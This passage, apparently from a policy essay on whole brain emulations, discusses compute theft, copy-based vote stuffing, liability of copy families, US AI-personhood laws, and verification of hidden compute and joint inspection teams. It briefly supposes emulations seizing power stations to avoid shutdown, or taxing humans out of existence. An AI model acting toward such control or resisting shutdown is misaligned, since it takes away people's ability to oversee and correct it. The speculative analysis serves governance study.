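Emulated diplomats could slow down to human speed for a meeting, while their colleagues kept thinking at full speed between sentences. Humans might also find emulations harder to trust because, as Hanson noted, emulations may have more conscious control over their faces and so show fewer signs of lying.

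### When computing power can be stolen

Eckersley and Sandberg treat computer security as a question of property rights over "CPU cycles", the steps a processor carries out. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can essentially enforce these rights, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing power is easy to steal.

An attacker could gain more by seizing computers than by bombing a city. Malicious software could erase the emulations on a computer and leave the hardware ready for the attacker's own emulations, whereas a bombed city loses much of its value and its surviving inhabitants may resist. The superorganism willing to accept a 90 per cent loss would have to rebuild after the war, but an attacker who stole computing power could start using it within minutes.

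Suppose two states each run a million emulations, and one takes over 30 per cent of the other's computers. The attacker can then run 1.3 million emulations against the other's 700,000, and can use the extra 300,000 to look for more security flaws. Where property is secure, a state that wants another 300,000 emulations has to buy or build computers for them, which takes time and requires new power stations that rivals can see being built.

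If theft is easy, each state has to worry that the other will steal first. Defensive efforts can make this worse, because one of the best ways to learn what a rival is planning is to break into its computers, and the rival can't easily tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to steal. *Hacker-AI and Cyberwar 2.0+* similarly argues that automated hacking would be cheap, favour whoever strikes first and let attackers frame an innocent country.

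Computers stolen remotely are still in the victim's territory, however, so a human government that noticed the theft could cut off their electricity. Theft would therefore change the balance of power between states only if it went unnoticed for a long time, if troops followed it, or if switching the computers off would do the victim too much harm. The last might be true of a state whose police and ministers run on the same machines.

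Eckersley and Sandberg think the safety of making emulation technology open also depends on computer security. They think openness would be safer if operators can keep the computers secure, presumably because many countries could then start together and none would have a secret lead for the others to fear. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they say openness may be more dangerous. Anyone who stole computing power could then download the software needed to fill it with emulations. They point to some arguments that computers can be made secure, and on that basis they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

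This advice is hard to reverse if it turns out to be wrong, because a government can't take back software it has published. It could instead keep the software secret and publish it once computers have proved secure, but secrecy might start the race that openness was supposed to prevent.

Recent evidence on stolen computing power is thin. Morag (2026), in *Mycelium Framework*, describes an underground advertisement for software that hijacks computers, sorts them by processor, graphics chip and other resources, and gives each one suitable work, such as running AI models or cracking passwords. Morag considers the sorting new, though the methods of breaking in are old. But these are a seller's claims, published by a security company, so they show little more than that criminals see a market. Stealing enough computing power to run emulations would be much harder. Sotala cites an estimate that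 one upload would most likely need between 10^18 and 10^25 operations a second, while a leading data-centre graphics chip manages roughly 10^15. Even at the low end, one emulation running at human speed would need about a thousand such chips, close enough together to exchange signals constantly. A thief who wanted an emulated army would therefore have to capture whole data centres rather than thousands of home computers.

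### Humans against emulations

Hanson considered what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized everyone else's property. He compared this to short people killing all the tall people one night. Short people could plausibly do it if they coordinated, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic groups, or slaves and their masters.

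He therefore recommended letting emulations live and work among ordinary people, and letting both groups lend and sell to each other through the same institutions. He thought it might be unwise to banish emulations to space or the seas, and especially unwise to tax them very heavily or treat them as property.

Emulations and humans would find it hard to integrate even if everyone wanted to. For an emulation running at 100 times human speed, an hour's lunch with a human friend would last more than four days. The emulation could slow down for the lunch, but it would then miss four days of its colleagues' lives. Most emulations would probably give up, and the two groups would drift apart even if no law separated them.

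Fear of being next is also a weaker deterrent when the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else. The line between biological humans and programs is clear, unlike the one between short and tall people. In 1972 Uganda's government expelled most of the country's Asian minority and gave their businesses to its supporters. The economy suffered badly, as Hanson would have expected, but the risk of this didn't stop the government.

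According to Scientific American, emulations would find a way to take all the income of biological humans, who would then die out unless the emulations gave them welfare. If emulations controlled the legislature, they could take the income through a tax, without a war.

Humans might also attack first. In most of Sandberg's cases, the earliest emulations use far more energy than a biological brain, and in a few, a single emulation needs more electricity than the world produces. The first emulations would depend on power stations that humans run and could shut down. Humans would become weaker as emulations got cheaper and more numerous, so people who expected to lose a later conflict would have the same reason to attack early as the weakening state in the earlier example. The emulations would know this too, and might want control of the power stations before anyone threatened to shut them down.

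Hanson's warning about revolt implies that owners have reason to fear their slaves. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* disputes this, arguing that modern democracies are stable partly because the people could overthrow the government. Emulations on private servers couldn't, the commenter argues, so governments wouldn't reliably defend their rights. This seems right for a captive on a sealed computer, who can't rebel however badly its owner treats it. Revolt is more likely from emulations that are legally property but run a port, a bank or a power grid.

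Captives who can't rebel could still cause a war. An emulated minister might learn that a company in another country is running stolen copies of her as slaves. Governments have used force to rescue their citizens abroad, and these captives would share the minister's childhood memories. If her copy family also held half the posts in the army, it would be hard to persuade her government to leave the matter to the courts.

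### Emulations fighting over hardware

Emulations wouldn't necessarily side with each other. As *3. Uploading* points out, uploads wouldn't share each other's goals any more than humans do.

Poor emulations would have a lot to gain by seizing hardware. A human tenant who stopped paying rent might save a third of her income, but an emulation that spends all its income on running costs would save most of it by seizing its computer, and could use the savings to run a copy. An emulation that is about to lose its hardware also has little to lose by fighting. Hanson's point about who might be next should apply more strongly here, because an emulation that takes its neighbour's computer gives others a reason to seize the thief's computer too.

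Such conflicts could seem very frequent to humans. Hanson expects that if many uploads are fast, historians will tell history from the uploads' point of view and care little how many calendar years have passed. If emulations running at 1,000 times human speed fought a war every 100 years of their own time, humans would see ten wars a year. The emulations would have to fight most of these wars with existing hardware, because factories could not replace it in time.

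An attacker who wanted the hardware would avoid bombing it, but one who only wanted to weaken a rival might bomb it. In *The Age of Em*, emulations might all live in a few giant cities, and Scientific American warns that a few big bombs could then wipe them out. Fast emulations have a good reason to live close together, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the world by cable, which feels like 100 seconds at 1,000 times human speed. Backups stored elsewhere would save many of the people in a bombed city, but they would need new computers to run on.

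Drone strikes in the Gulf took AI data centres offline within minutes, and businesses rushed to move their work elsewhere, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s real infrastructure might be sitting in your living room*. Emulations could also move after a strike, but only if other computers had room for them. Suppose the world's computers can run 100 million emulations at full speed and are running 80 million when a strike destroys 30 per cent of the computers. The rest can run 70 million, so 10 million emulations have no computer, and they may try to take one.

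Emulations have a peaceful option that biological refugees don't, because all 80 million could keep running if each slowed down by an eighth. But in a dispute over hardware, whoever slows down first gives the others more time to think.

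## Votes, legal personhood and responsibility when people can be copied

Emulations could settle a dispute over hardware by voting instead of fighting, but then whoever made the most voters would win. Suppose a city has 1,000 citizens, all emulations running at human speed, with one vote each. The day before an election, one of them, Irene, makes 1,001 copies of herself. The copies could then outvote Irene and the other 999 citizens combined.

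At a running cost of 10 a year, 1,001 copies cost about 27 to run for a day, less than one emulation costs to run for three years. Irene can delete or store them after the count. Someone who buys votes can't check whether the voters kept their side of the deal, because the ballot is secret. Irene doesn't need to check, since her copies had her opinions yesterday and will almost certainly vote as she would.

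Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn of elections that go to whoever can afford the most "voting-clones". They point out that if digital minds were a large majority, democratic principles would also entitle them to control welfare payments and the property system. Irene's copies could vote to take the other citizens' computers. Hanson wrote in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) raises the same worry about a company that creates large numbers of digital voters.

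### Five other ways to count

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. The table compares this rule with four others, for a case where the last election was four years ago.

| Rule | Votes for Irene's family | Votes for everyone else | A new copy's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 1,002 | 999 | 1 |
| One vote per copy family | 1 | 999 | A say in the family's vote |
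| Irene's vote divided equally among her and her copies | 1 | 999 | 1/1,002 |
| One-year waiting period | 1 | 999 | 0 |
| One vote per year of running time since the last election | 6.7 | 3,996 | 0.003 |
| Two chambers, one elected by persons and one by families | 1,002 in one, 1 in the other | 999 in each | 1 in one, a say in the other |

If each family of copies has one vote, its members have to agree on how to use it. Hanson thinks large families could find obvious candidates to represent them in legislatures. That is plausible soon after copying, but less so once some copies have spent ten years managing the others. If the family decides by majority, 502 members in a family of 1,002 can decide the vote for everyone. Courts would also have to decide when an edited copy is different enough to found a new family. An employer who wanted more votes could scan more people who share the employer's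 opinions.

Dividing the vote lets copies vote differently, but the shares quickly become tiny. If each copying splits the copier's vote in half, a copy ten generations from the original has 1/1,024 of a vote. Legislators must also decide what happens to a copy's share when that copy is deleted. If the share returns to the original, she gains from deleting copies who disagree with her.

These two rules would also give emulations as a group almost no power. If biological humans kept one vote each, ten billion emulations from Hanson's 1,000 or so families might share only 1,000 votes, while the humans would have billions. The humans could then vote to make emulations property.

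A waiting period is the easiest rule to exploit. If the year is measured in calendar time, Irene can make her copies early and keep them in storage until they qualify. If it is a year of experience, copies running at 1,000 times human speed finish it in under nine hours, though this costs the full 10 each. Copies that live for only eight hours never qualify. An employer could also replace every worker with a fresh copy after eleven months, so that none of them ever votes on how employers may treat workers.

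If votes are weighted by running time, copies made just before an election count for little, but people can buy voting weight. For 40,000, someone could run a single copy at 1,000 times human speed for four years, giving it as much weight as the original 1,000 citizens combined. Whoever controls the computers could also reduce the weight of an opponent's vote by pausing her.

Most of the running time in Hanson's economy belongs to short-lived worker copies, who would be gone by election day. If their families voted on their behalf, each copy would add to its family's power without gaining any itself. The original US Constitution similarly counted three-fifths of each state's slaves when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slave states more seats on account of people who couldn't vote.

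With two chambers, Irene's copies control one and can block new laws, but they can't pass any without the other chamber's agreement. This protects both sides against new laws but not against existing ones. Before the American Civil War, the House twice voted to keep slavery out of land taken from Mexico, but the Senate never agreed. If emulations started out as property, the chamber that humans controlled could keep them that way by blocking any law to free them.

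None of these rules stops Irene while giving each new copy a full vote in everything, because full votes for new copies are what she needs. A society that wants copies to vote as equals therefore has to limit how many copies people can make.

### Limiting copies instead of votes

Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions*, which offers all its claims tentatively, says that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Copying a carefully chosen voter would be enough to produce them, without designing a mind from scratch.

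In the earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom test such limits by asking whether people would accept them for humans. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably regulate it, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system. They might issue a limited number of permits, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If such rules would be acceptable for humans, they may also be acceptable for digital minds.

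A bond would be a good defence against Irene. On the retirement fund's assumptions, about 25 keeps one emulation running at human speed indefinitely, so bonds for 1,001 copies would cost her about 25,000, instead of 27 to run them for a day. Unlike a vote, the bond would also let each copy refuse a bad job without losing its hardware. But it wouldn't stop a rich family, and it would give employers another reason to make copies illegally.

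Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove one incentive for making them. This is uncomfortable because the copies didn't break the law. A copy made by a thief would lose political power because of a crime committed against it. They reply that two minds can have equal moral status without the law treating them the same in every respect. That may justify withholding a vote but not the right to quit, since a copy that can quit is less valuable to whoever made it.

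Shulman and Bostrom also consider reserving special privileges for humans. They ask whether this would be akin to racial supremacy, and warn that earlier generations used similar arguments to justify oppressing other people. One defence is that digital minds may be so unlike humans that different treatment is fair, but they say this doesn't apply to minds very similar to ours, such as whole brain emulations.

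Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise. Digital minds might become so productive that humans would do extremely well with 0.01 per cent of all resources, while the digital minds would lose almost nothing. The agreement would be hard to keep once humans were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it, though they ask whether engineering people's consent in this way is objectionable. With emulations, this would mean scanning only people who defer to biological humans, or editing the others so that they do.

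*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper confuses individuals who benefit more from resources than any human with populations that outnumber humans. The objection is fair, and only the numbers matter for voting. None of Irene's copies has a stronger claim than her neighbours, but the copies outnumber them.

### Which copy answers for a crime?

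Suppose one of Irene's copies steals 1,000 on Monday morning, sends the money to her family and is deleted at five o'clock as planned. The police may recover the money if they trace it, but the copy who stole it is no longer there to punish. The rest of the family were made from a snapshot taken on Sunday and know nothing about the theft. If only the guilty copy is responsible, a family can commit crimes through members who expect to be deleted anyway.

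Hanson suggests in a footnote to his 1994 essay that the law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them does. He calls this viable, though perhaps not optimal. He would use fines where possible, so that families could insure themselves against their members' crimes.

If the police solve one theft in five, the fine for stealing 1,000 has to exceed 5,000 to deter thieves. A copy on a subsistence wage can't pay that, but a family of 10,000 copies can if each pays about 0.5. If courts convict one member in 10,000 each year, insurance against such fines costs at least 0.5 per copy per year, or 5 per cent of a copy's running cost. A family that halved this premium could undercut its rivals.

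The family would therefore have a strong reason to police its members. Medieval English law created the same incentive by putting men into groups called tithings and fining any group that failed to produce a member accused of a crime. Policing in a copy family could go much further, with its insurer asking for regular snapshots, secret tests of honesty and the right to inspect members' memories. The insurer might also want the family to delete a member who seems likely to offend, since a new copy costs less than a fine.

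Copies also tend to give in to the same temptations, and if all 10,000 committed the same fraud, the fines would come to 50 million. An insurer could cap its payout, but the family would then have to cover the rest and watch its members even more closely.

A copy that wanted to leave its family would also be a problem, because the family would still have to pay for its crimes. The law could end the family's liability once the copy had bought its own insurance. The law would have to excuse families from paying for crimes that a captor forced a stolen copy to commit, though guilty families would then claim that the culprit had been stolen.

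If Irene kills someone on Monday and copies herself on Tuesday, every copy remembers doing it. Bostrom and Shulman note that the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and that related copies may share responsibility in a similar way. Punishing only one of them would let Irene escape punishment by making a copy that goes free. The victim's family should receive compensation only once, however, and the copies could split the cost.

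The same applies to debts. If only the original borrower owed the money, she could give her savings to a copy and have herself deleted. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse anyone whose relative had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the family as a whole. Either policy would discourage default, since a family without credit couldn't pay for new copies, but it would also give 999 relatives a reason to take control of one debtor's wages.

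Bostrom and Shulman add that people willing to sacrifice themselves for a group don't fear personal punishment. They suggest sanctions might have to target the group's goals or whoever created its members. Holding the creator responsible seems better than holding every copy responsible, at least when the creator still exists and chose the copy's work. Under this rule, Irene would be responsible for copies she sent out to steal, but the copies wouldn't be responsible for each other.

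### What American law says now

None of these rules would help an emulation that the law doesn't recognise as a person. Several US states have already passed laws that might exclude emulations, though the sponsors weren't thinking of them. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) describes how the Idaho legislator Tammy Nichols warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves.

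Idaho's governor signed the resulting bill on 31 March 2022, and it took effect on 1 July, according to LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022). The text in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars the state from granting personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. It lets existing corporations remain legal persons.

A Utah law that took effect on 1 May 2024 forbids government bodies, including courts and the legislature itself, to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence (Utah Legislature, 2024). The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

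Ohio's House Bill 469, which was also pending in June 2026, would declare that no AI system counts as conscious or self-aware. According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, the bill would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts, running companies or marrying. If an AI system caused harm, its human owners or developers would be liable. If this liability rule applied to emulations, owners would have the same reason to watch them closely that families have under family liability.

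The newest law is Tennessee's, which became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), it excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

AI Frontiers counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and enacted bans in four, including North Dakota in 2023. But Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban before passing their bill and left only a general definition of "person", which reduces the count of enacted bans to three.

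### Would these laws cover an emulated human?

Tennessee's almost certainly would, because an emulation is a software program. A Missouri House bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would too. It defines artificial intelligence as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating human-like cognitive functions", which fairly describes an emulation.

Idaho and Utah don't define artificial intelligence. A lawyer could argue that an emulation isn't artificial intelligence, because nobody designed its mind. The other side could reply that the emulation is a program, or that the computer running it is an inanimate object. In Idaho, the lawyer could also argue that the emulation has kept the personhood of the person scanned, so the state isn't granting anything. This argument would be strongest if a destructive scan left only one emulation, and weakest for one of a million copies.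 It would probably fail in Utah, which also bars courts from recognising such personhood.

Utah's statute also defines "human being" as a member of the species Homo sapiens, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026). An emulation has no human body or DNA. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that both states have statutes suggesting that embryos are people, and that the states justify this by genetics. By that test, an embryo has a stronger claim to personhood than an emulation that remembers forty years of human life.

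No court has ruled on any of this, and legislators could amend the laws if someone built an emulation. The Regulatory Review criticises such laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. It proposes making them lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or requiring a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. A working emulation would be an obvious reason for a review, but its owners might lobby against it.

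### What a ban on slavery would protect

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery without saying who can be a slave. The international Slavery Convention of 1926 is narrower because it defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises powers of ownership. If an emulation isn't a person, owning it isn't slavery under that definition.

American courts have read the amendment in a similar way. In 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a case that the animal rights group PETA had brought on behalf of five orcas at SeaWorld, because the amendment protects only persons. An emulation would have a better case than an orca, because it could describe its captivity in court and might remember being a citizen. A state law couldn't settle the question, since the federal Constitution overrides state law. But somebody would have to bring the case, and a captive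 on a private server may have no way to contact a lawyer.

Until an emulation won legal personhood, it would have roughly the protection that property has. A court could order a thief to compensate the owner of a stolen copy, but wouldn't have to consider whether the copy wanted to go back. The owner might also be able to delete the copy without committing a crime.

The law can protect beings without calling them persons, as it does when it bans cruelty to animals. A similar law could make it a crime to torture an emulation. Of the three rights that make up full-control slavery, this would limit the owner's control over the emulation's pain but not over its actions or income. The owner could still sell the emulation, make it work every waking hour and delete it painlessly.

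Legal personhood doesn't have to include a vote. Corporations can own property and sue but can't vote. Liebman describes a "bundle theory" on which personhood is a collection of separate rights and duties. AI Frontiers suggests that a ban on AI voting alone would deal with mass-produced voters better than a ban on personhood. Irene's copies are a good reason to limit votes or copying, but letting each copy own its computer, sue its employer and leave would not help her win an election.

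Utah's law makes this compromise difficult. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or other legal person, and forbids courts to recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence. A later legislature could repeal the law, but the emulations it excludes would have no vote in electing that legislature.

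## Institutions that could prevent coercion

A ban on slavery would stop courts from enforcing ownership of emulations. But free emulations can still sign terrible contracts, be copied by thieves or be coerced by governments. The table rates eight institutions against these four threats. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments in earlier sections, and they assume somebody tries to enforce each rule. "Strong" means the institution would remove most of the threat, and "backfires" means it could make the threat worse.

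| Institution | Legal ownership | Harsh contracts | Pirated copies | Coercion by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property in one's own data and keys | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Right to leave one host for another | Strong | Partial | None | Partial |
| Right to be paused or deleted on request | Partial | Partial | None | Weak |
| Required endowment for each new copy | Weak | Strong | Backfires | Weak |
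| Licences and registers for copying | Weak | Partial | Partial | Backfires |
| Trusted hosts with outside audits | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Rewards for reporting hidden copies | None | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Integration, contract and low wages | Partial | Backfires | Partial | Weak |

None of them is strong against piracy or against a state.

### Rights for emulations

If the law makes every emulation the owner of its own data, nobody else can own the emulation. This works only if the emulation can't sell the data or pledge them for a loan, because otherwise a buyer or lender could end up owning a person. Ownership also makes unauthorised copying theft, so an emulation could sue anyone who runs a pirated copy of it, but it would have to find the copy first. The state can still override this protection by changing the law or demanding the keys to the data.

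Encryption keys give an emulation some protection even without a court. A former host that secretly kept an encrypted snapshot can't run it without the key, though the host may have copied the emulation earlier, while running it.

A right to leave is useless unless the host has to hand over the emulation's data quickly, in a form that other hosts can run. The transfer time depends on how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates from about 5 × 10^15 to 10^28 bits. Over a link carrying 100 billion bits a second, an emulation at the low end would take 14 hours to transfer, and one at the high end would take over three billion years. An emulation that large could leave only by taking its hardware along, so the law would have to let it buy the machine.

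Leaving helps against a harsh contract only if another host offers better terms, and hosts could agree not to take each other's customers. Leaving can help against a state if another country accepts refugees and their data can cross the border. A kidnapper would ignore the right to leave.

A right to be paused or deleted, if it covers every snapshot, limits how much an owner or employer can hurt an emulation, but it does little to improve the terms of a contract. Employers might forge deletion requests to get rid of witnesses, so it would be safer to pause the emulation first, send its data to someone independent and delete the data only after a waiting period. Kidnappers wouldn't honour the right, and a government that wanted to keep a prisoner could suspend the right.

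### Rules for making copies

An endowment lets a new copy refuse work and keep running. The earlier figure of about 25, enough for life at human speed, protects a copy very well, but for a copy needed for only eight hours it costs nearly 3,000 times as much as the hardware. The smaller fund of 0.025, which pays for a slow retirement, adds only a quarter of one per cent to the running cost of a copy that works for a year first. A legislature worried about competition could therefore start with the smaller fund.

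An independent trustee would have to hold a copy's endowment, since an employer who held it could withhold it. If the law let someone own the copy, the owner would presumably own the endowment too. A state could also freeze it. Endowments also encourage piracy, because anyone who makes an illegal copy avoids funding one.

A licensing office could read the contract before an emulation is copied, reject the worst terms and check that the endowment exists. If police found an emulation, a register would help them work out whether it was pirated. But pirates wouldn't register their copies, and if slavery were legal, the office might just record who owned whom.

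With a complete register, a government would also know where every emulation runs, and licensing would let it decide who may have copies. The Netherlands kept unusually detailed population registers before the Second World War, and they helped the German occupiers find Jews. A government could use a register of emulations in the same way to arrest a whole copy family.

### Auditors, informers and Hanson's alternative

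Outside auditors could check facts that an emulation can't verify itself, such as whether its wages exist and whether its lawyer is real. They could also make theft from an audited host harder. But auditors only check whether a host obeys the law, so a slave owner can pass the audit where slavery is legal. A state can also usually overrule auditors it has licensed.

Nuclear inspections offer a precedent, but their methods would be less useful for emulations, which can be copied. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the International Atomic Energy Agency puts tamper-evident seals on nuclear material so that inspectors can tell if anyone has moved it. A seal on a computer would show that somebody had opened it, but a thief could copy an emulation over the network without opening or moving the computer.

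Rewards could make piracy much riskier for captors who need helpers. If a captor has ten helpers, each with a 5 per cent chance per year of reporting him, the chance that at least one reports him is about 40 per cent a year. If he gains 35 a year from each captive, a fine of about 90 per captive is enough to deter him. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery, the fine would have to be 35,000.

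In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say that their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Ten copies of one loyal person would probably all stay silent. Rewards could also tempt people to plant a copy on a neighbour's computer and then report the neighbour. Whistleblower programmes don't help where owning emulated minds is legal, because there is no crime to report, and informing on a state is dangerous unless the informer can reach another state.

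Hanson would rely mostly on integration, contracts and wages near subsistence. Low wages reduce the profit from slavery, and integration gives emulations allies against it. But low wages also make it harder for an emulation to negotiate a good contract. Thieves could still profit from stealing emulations that have specialist skills or know secrets, and a government that wants obedient soldiers may not care what they would earn elsewhere.

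This approach needs less policing than a minimum wage, but it still depends on property rights, as Hanson accepts on Overcoming Bias. Somebody would have to find the captives before a court could enforce those rights.

### How to find a hidden captive

Hanson thought finding hidden captives might require continually inspecting every object that could contain a computer. Researchers have studied the related problem of how states could check that nobody is secretly using large numbers of chips to develop AI.

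Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how large a site must be for outsiders to recognise it. They measure size in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which does roughly 10^15 operations a second. The table adds estimates of how many captives such a site could run at human speed, based on two guesses about the computing power one emulation needs. The lower guess comes from *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which follows a survey by Joe Carlsmith. It covers the computing power needed to match a brain's abilities, and a faithful emulation may need more.

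| Chips | What an outsider could notice | Captives at 10^15 operations a second each | Captives at 10^18 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant and a steady 10 megawatts of power use | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 100 | None at full speed |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They cite software that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

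As hardware improves, more captive emulations will fit in the same space. Police would therefore have their best chance of finding them in the early years, which is also when owners have the most to gain from holding them. But if powerful hardware is already common when the first emulation runs, captives may never be easy to find.

A captor who hides a site is more likely to escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. If an emulation needed only one chip, those could run about a million captives.

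In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) think a large data center is unlikely to be hidden on the seabed, partly because big clusters need constant repairs by hand. They think underground sites or ones disguised as ordinary industry are more likely. They also find that satellites and ship tracking would be best at detecting an underwater site while it was being built or serviced, so inspectors who missed the construction might have lost their best chance to find it.

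### Why finding the computer isn't enough

Inspectors who find a computer still have to work out what it is doing, and they can't just read its work if that work is encrypted. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that measuring power use alone limits hidden computing only weakly, though additional checks help.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors could later pick a fingerprint, ask the operator for the data behind it and rerun the declared work to check that it gives the same result. This makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but doesn't directly stop the work. It could catch someone who sells accounts prepared by captive emulations as the output of ordinary software,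 because rerunning the software wouldn't reproduce them. Someone who keeps a captive to torture it could still escape detection, since nothing has to leave the data centre.

Rerunning the work also raises a problem that AI inspectors may not have. If the declared work is a day in the life of a free emulation, rerunning it starts another copy of that person. Unless the emulation had agreed beforehand, inspectors would create an unauthorised copy for every day they checked.

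Inspectors cannot have software that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will ever run a person. If they had it, they could also find out whether any program P ever finishes. They would write a second program that runs P and then, if P finishes, starts an emulation from a snapshot, and they would use the software to check whether this second program ever runs a person. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

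Inspectors might still recognise most emulations despite the proof, and could ban any program they couldn't understand. But then everyone would need approval for new software, and encrypted computing would probably be illegal. An approved program might also be flexible enough to run an emulation inside it, just as players can build working computers inside some video games.

The proposals for AI treaties avoid much of this by ignoring small users. Baker and colleagues cover only the use of thousands of chips for months, partly to limit government overreach, and warn that smaller uses could go undetected within the margin of error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes leaving out computers that can't support large training runs, such as personal computers. That exemption makes sense for a treaty on AI training, but a personal computer might one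 day be able to run an enslaved emulation.

Random checks have the same limitation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 random records gives a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. If one emulation in a million were a captive, checking 3,200 emulations would give only about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one. Random checks can expose slavery on a large scale, but they give an individual captive very little protection.

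### An inspector who could enslave everyone

A government trying to find every captive could ban computers that its inspectors can't open, make everyone hand over their encryption keys and let inspectors read emulations' memories. Reading memories seems necessary because a captive may sincerely believe the captor's story that it is free.

But anyone who can read an emulation's complete state can also copy it. The inspectors would have a snapshot of every emulation and the keys needed to run it. They could start a million copies of an engineer, or question a dissident under torture and then delete the evidence. There might be no one left to catch them, since the government would have made it illegal to keep a computer it couldn't inspect.

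Baker and colleagues warn that checks on AI could concentrate information and power. Their suggestions include devices that reveal only whether a test has passed, and a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement action. Similarly, software could search an emulation's memories and report only whether it was a captive. The government would need to convince everyone else that the software did nothing more.

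### Shulman's joint inspection teams

Shulman proposes that parties that distrust each other carry out inspections jointly. He imagines two rival states, each with a government staffed by copies from a different superorganism. Copies from both would inspect the two countries as a team. They would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and would all receive the same sensory feeds. Each could independently alert the outside world if another party broke the treaty.

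The inspected country also needs protection from the team. The team's messages would have to be short and public so that members couldn't send secrets in code, and the team would regularly go back to a saved state and forget what it had seen.

Computer scientists have proposed something similar with AI models. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), a model that both sides trust looks at their secrets, keeps no memory of them and may give only approved answers, such as "first" or "second". *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running such models in secure hardware that gives several parties evidence of what the model did. These designs are for private calculations, which are much easier than searching a hostile country.

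Limiting a team to short messages would be very effective at preventing the theft of emulated people. Even on the lowest estimate of an emulation's size, a team that sent 100 characters every second would need about 200,000 years to smuggle one out. An encryption key could fit in a single message, so it would be safer to allow only two answers, "compliant" and "violation". A disloyal member who could send one answer a day would then need over eight months to leak a 256-bit key, and somebody would notice that about half the answers were "violation".

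Keeping the inspected country from deceiving the team would be harder. The country could build a fake data centre or feed false images to the sensors. If it stole the team's snapshot, it could test different fakes on copies of the team until one fake passed. The real team would have no memory of earlier visits that might make it suspicious. Rotating the members and letting outsiders choose the sites and questions at the last minute would help.

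The teams would also need hardware that both sides trusted. Cankaya and colleagues cite research concluding that no single technique can adequately protect chips against tampering by a highly capable adversary. Their own device works without processors that both sides have to trust, but it checks data passing through cables rather than running a team of inspectors.

A more basic problem is that the inspectors in Shulman's proposal represent governments, and if those governments all profit from slavery, none has a reason to report it. Five parties that each had an independent 50 per cent chance of covering up a crime would all do so only about 3 per cent of the time, but a shared interest in slavery would make a joint cover-up more likely. Adding biological humans and emulations from ordinary families to the inspection teams would reduce this risk. Former captives might be especially good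 members because they would know how captors deceive people.

An alarm is also useful only if someone outside can respond. Two states of similar strength can threaten each other, but a weak state that catches a strong one may be unable to respond. Shulman's teams therefore seem best suited to stopping a powerful rival from secretly building an army of copies. They would do much less for captives whom every government was willing to ignore.

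### Why strict countries might fall behind

If a country refuses to admit inspectors, even honest ones can't help the captives there. Shulman fears that such a country would outgrow the others, which might then drop their own rules to keep up.

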